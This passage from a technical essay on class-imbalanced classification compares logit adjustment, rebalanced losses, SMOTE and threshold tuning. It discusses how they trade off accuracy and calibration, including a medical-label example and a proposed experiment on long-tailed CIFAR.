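Most of the gain comes from changing the decisions of a plainly trained network. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the remaining differences are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, except on CIFAR-100-LT, where the gap is two points and the smallest classes have only about five images each. With a larger network and longer training on iNaturalist, Menon and colleagues' two versions came within 0.03 points of each other.

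A user can convert an ideal logit-adjusted model's probabilities back to those for the class frequencies in the training data, so even if the logit-adjusted loss did have an advantage in accuracy on rare classes, that would not show that better accuracy requires worse calibration.

There is still a trade-off between accuracy on rare (tail) classes and accuracy on common (head) classes. When Zhu and colleagues increased the strength of the offsets on Places-LT from 1.1 to 1.6, accuracy on tail classes rose from 20% to 29% and accuracy on head classes fell from 35% to 31%. When two classes overlap, moving the boundary between them raises accuracy on one and lowers it on the other, however good the predicted probabilities are.

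### Tests on two-class data

Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, compared threshold tuning with rebalancing on 45 two-class tasks, 30 of them synthetic. Musayev chose each threshold on validation data and measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives found). The table gives the average change in F1 relative to the same type of model with no rebalancing and a 50% threshold.

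| Model | Threshold tuned | SMOTE and threshold tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Musayev reports that SMOTE did better than threshold tuning on average, but that advantage comes entirely from the neural network. For the other three models, tuning the threshold alone did better. The ovarian tumour study likewise found that a lower threshold gave almost the same sensitivity as balancing the data.

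The neural network is an exception to the argument. With plain training, it had the worst calibration of the four, with an average ECE of 0.086 against 0.012 to 0.027 for the others. Early stopping may be the cause. Musayev used it for this network, and in scikit-learn it ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. A network can have high accuracy while ignoring a rare class. If so, SMOTE would help by prolonging training until the network had learned something about that class. A stopping rule based on log loss might have a similar effect without changing the class mix.

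#### Why calibration error did not predict the benefit of tuning

Musayev expected badly calibrated models to gain most from a new threshold, but ECE had almost no correlation with the gain (−0.09). The separation of probabilities from decisions explains why a strong correlation was unlikely. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 · (correct alarms) / (positives + alarms)

Predicting the rare class for one more case, which has probability p of belonging to it, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold for a calibrated model is therefore half its best F1, so even a perfectly calibrated model usually gains from lowering the threshold below 50%.

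In the same study, the random forest result on a credit-card fraud dataset fits this rule. The model's F1 of 0.86 implies a best threshold of 43%, and the tuned threshold averaged 42%. Moving the threshold from 50% made almost no difference. For logistic regression, the rule implies 38%, but the tuned threshold averaged 12%, which suggests that the model underestimated the risk of fraud near the cut-off. Tuning still improved its F1. With two classes, a model only has to rank cases correctly for a good threshold to exist, and Elkan recommends finding it by experiment for classifiers that rank well but give extreme probabilities.

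The same reasoning applies to a result from Liu, whose tree ensembles had an average F1 of 0.546 after SMOTE and 0.511 after SMOTE and Platt scaling. Liu concludes that good probabilities and good labels can be diverging goals, but the drop mostly reflects the choice of threshold and the training data that Liu held back to fit the Platt scaling. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order but changes their probabilities, so the best threshold changes too. Liu used 50% for both scores, whereas a calibrated model with an F1 near 0.5 should use about 25% to maximize F1.

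### Reasons to change the loss anyway

Some systems need only a label. An app that names the plant in a photograph doesn't need to show a probability, so a developer who wants equal accuracy on common and rare species has no reason to avoid a rebalanced loss. Rebalancing also helps on benchmarks with balanced test sets. On CIFAR-100-LT, the two points that Menon and colleagues gained by training with the offsets are a worthwhile improvement if only the label matters.

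Adjusting afterwards also depends on the quality of the probabilities. With two classes, one threshold can correct for many errors, but with 1,000 classes the label depends on how all the adjusted logits compare. Aimar and colleagues' ensemble needed mixup for this reason. Menon and colleagues advise calibrating a network before adjusting it, or tuning the strength of the adjustment. On CIFAR-10-LT, the best strength cut the balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%, below the 22.3% of the untuned loss. Menon and colleagues report the best value they found, so the gain in practice may be smaller.

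Jagati and colleagues object that offsets applied after training correct a model's decision boundary but cannot influence how it learns, especially early on. The results on CIFAR-100-LT and Musayev's neural network are consistent with this. If a network never learns to recognize a tail class, it has no useful probability to adjust. This is a good reason to change the loss, but it doesn't justify showing users the unconverted probabilities.

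### A 5% risk with the label "disease"

A system may show users both a label and a probability. Suppose that, for a disease with a prevalence of 1%, the system chooses labels to maximize balanced accuracy and calibrates probabilities to the natural class mix. A patient with a 5% risk is above the 1% threshold for the disease label, so the system shows "disease, 5%".

Both outputs are correct by different standards, but a reader will probably think the label names the most likely class. Showing the balanced-mix probability of 84% would remove the contradiction, but it would give the patient a false risk. It would be better to change the label to "Refer for testing, 5% risk", which gives the patient both the recommended action and the probability of disease. Elkan treats a prediction as an action, and it can be right to act as if one class were true when another is more probable, as when a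 bank refuses a large payment that is probably legitimate.

Changing the predicted label does not help if balanced accuracy is the wrong goal. The skin lesion described earlier had probabilities of 70% for nevus, 25% for melanoma and 5% for dermatofibroma, and the label with the best balanced accuracy is dermatofibroma, which is harmless. Balanced accuracy gives a missed dermatofibroma almost ten times the weight of a missed melanoma because the collection has almost ten times as many melanomas. No clinic would weigh the two errors that way. If missing a melanoma is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is a 10% risk of melanoma, so a patient with a 25% risk should see a specialist.

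The two outputs can also make a calibration test misleading. The patient with a 5% risk is labeled "disease", and the probability of that label is 5%, but software that uses the highest probability as the confidence will record 95%. If 5% of such patients are sick, the label is right 5% of the time, and the software will report a 90-point gap between confidence and accuracy even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

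### An experiment that could settle the question

Menon and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues compared accuracy without measuring what happened to the probabilities. Many calibration studies do the reverse and test a rebalanced model's outputs without first converting them to the mix of the test set. An experiment that combined the two would have four steps:

1. Train the same network with plain cross-entropy and with a rebalanced loss, using several random seeds and equal effort on tuning.
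2. Convert both networks' probabilities to the natural mix, then fit the same correction to each, with one temperature and one offset per class, on the same calibration data.
3. Measure log loss and calibration error at the natural mix.
4. Divide the same corrected probabilities by the class shares, choose the class with the highest result and measure balanced accuracy.

If the rebalanced network keeps its advantage in balanced accuracy and its corrected probabilities are as good as the plain network's, the original calibration error came from treating its outputs as probabilities for the wrong class mix or from overconfidence that a single temperature can fix. If it keeps that advantage but its corrected probabilities are still worse at the natural class mix, balanced accuracy and calibration conflict for that network and amount of data.

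Accuracy on rare classes can conflict with calibration when a model is too simple to fit every input, because class weights then affect where it makes its errors. Repeating the experiment with larger networks and more images of rare classes would test this explanation, since a conflict caused by limited capacity or scarce data should shrink. Even if it didn't shrink, a developer could train one network to predict the labels and another to predict the probabilities.

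The long-tailed CIFAR datasets suit this experiment. At an imbalance ratio of 100, the standard procedure discards 495 of the 500 training images in the smallest class of CIFAR-100. Researchers could use those images to fit the offsets and to measure calibration on rare classes far more precisely than the 100 test images per class allow.
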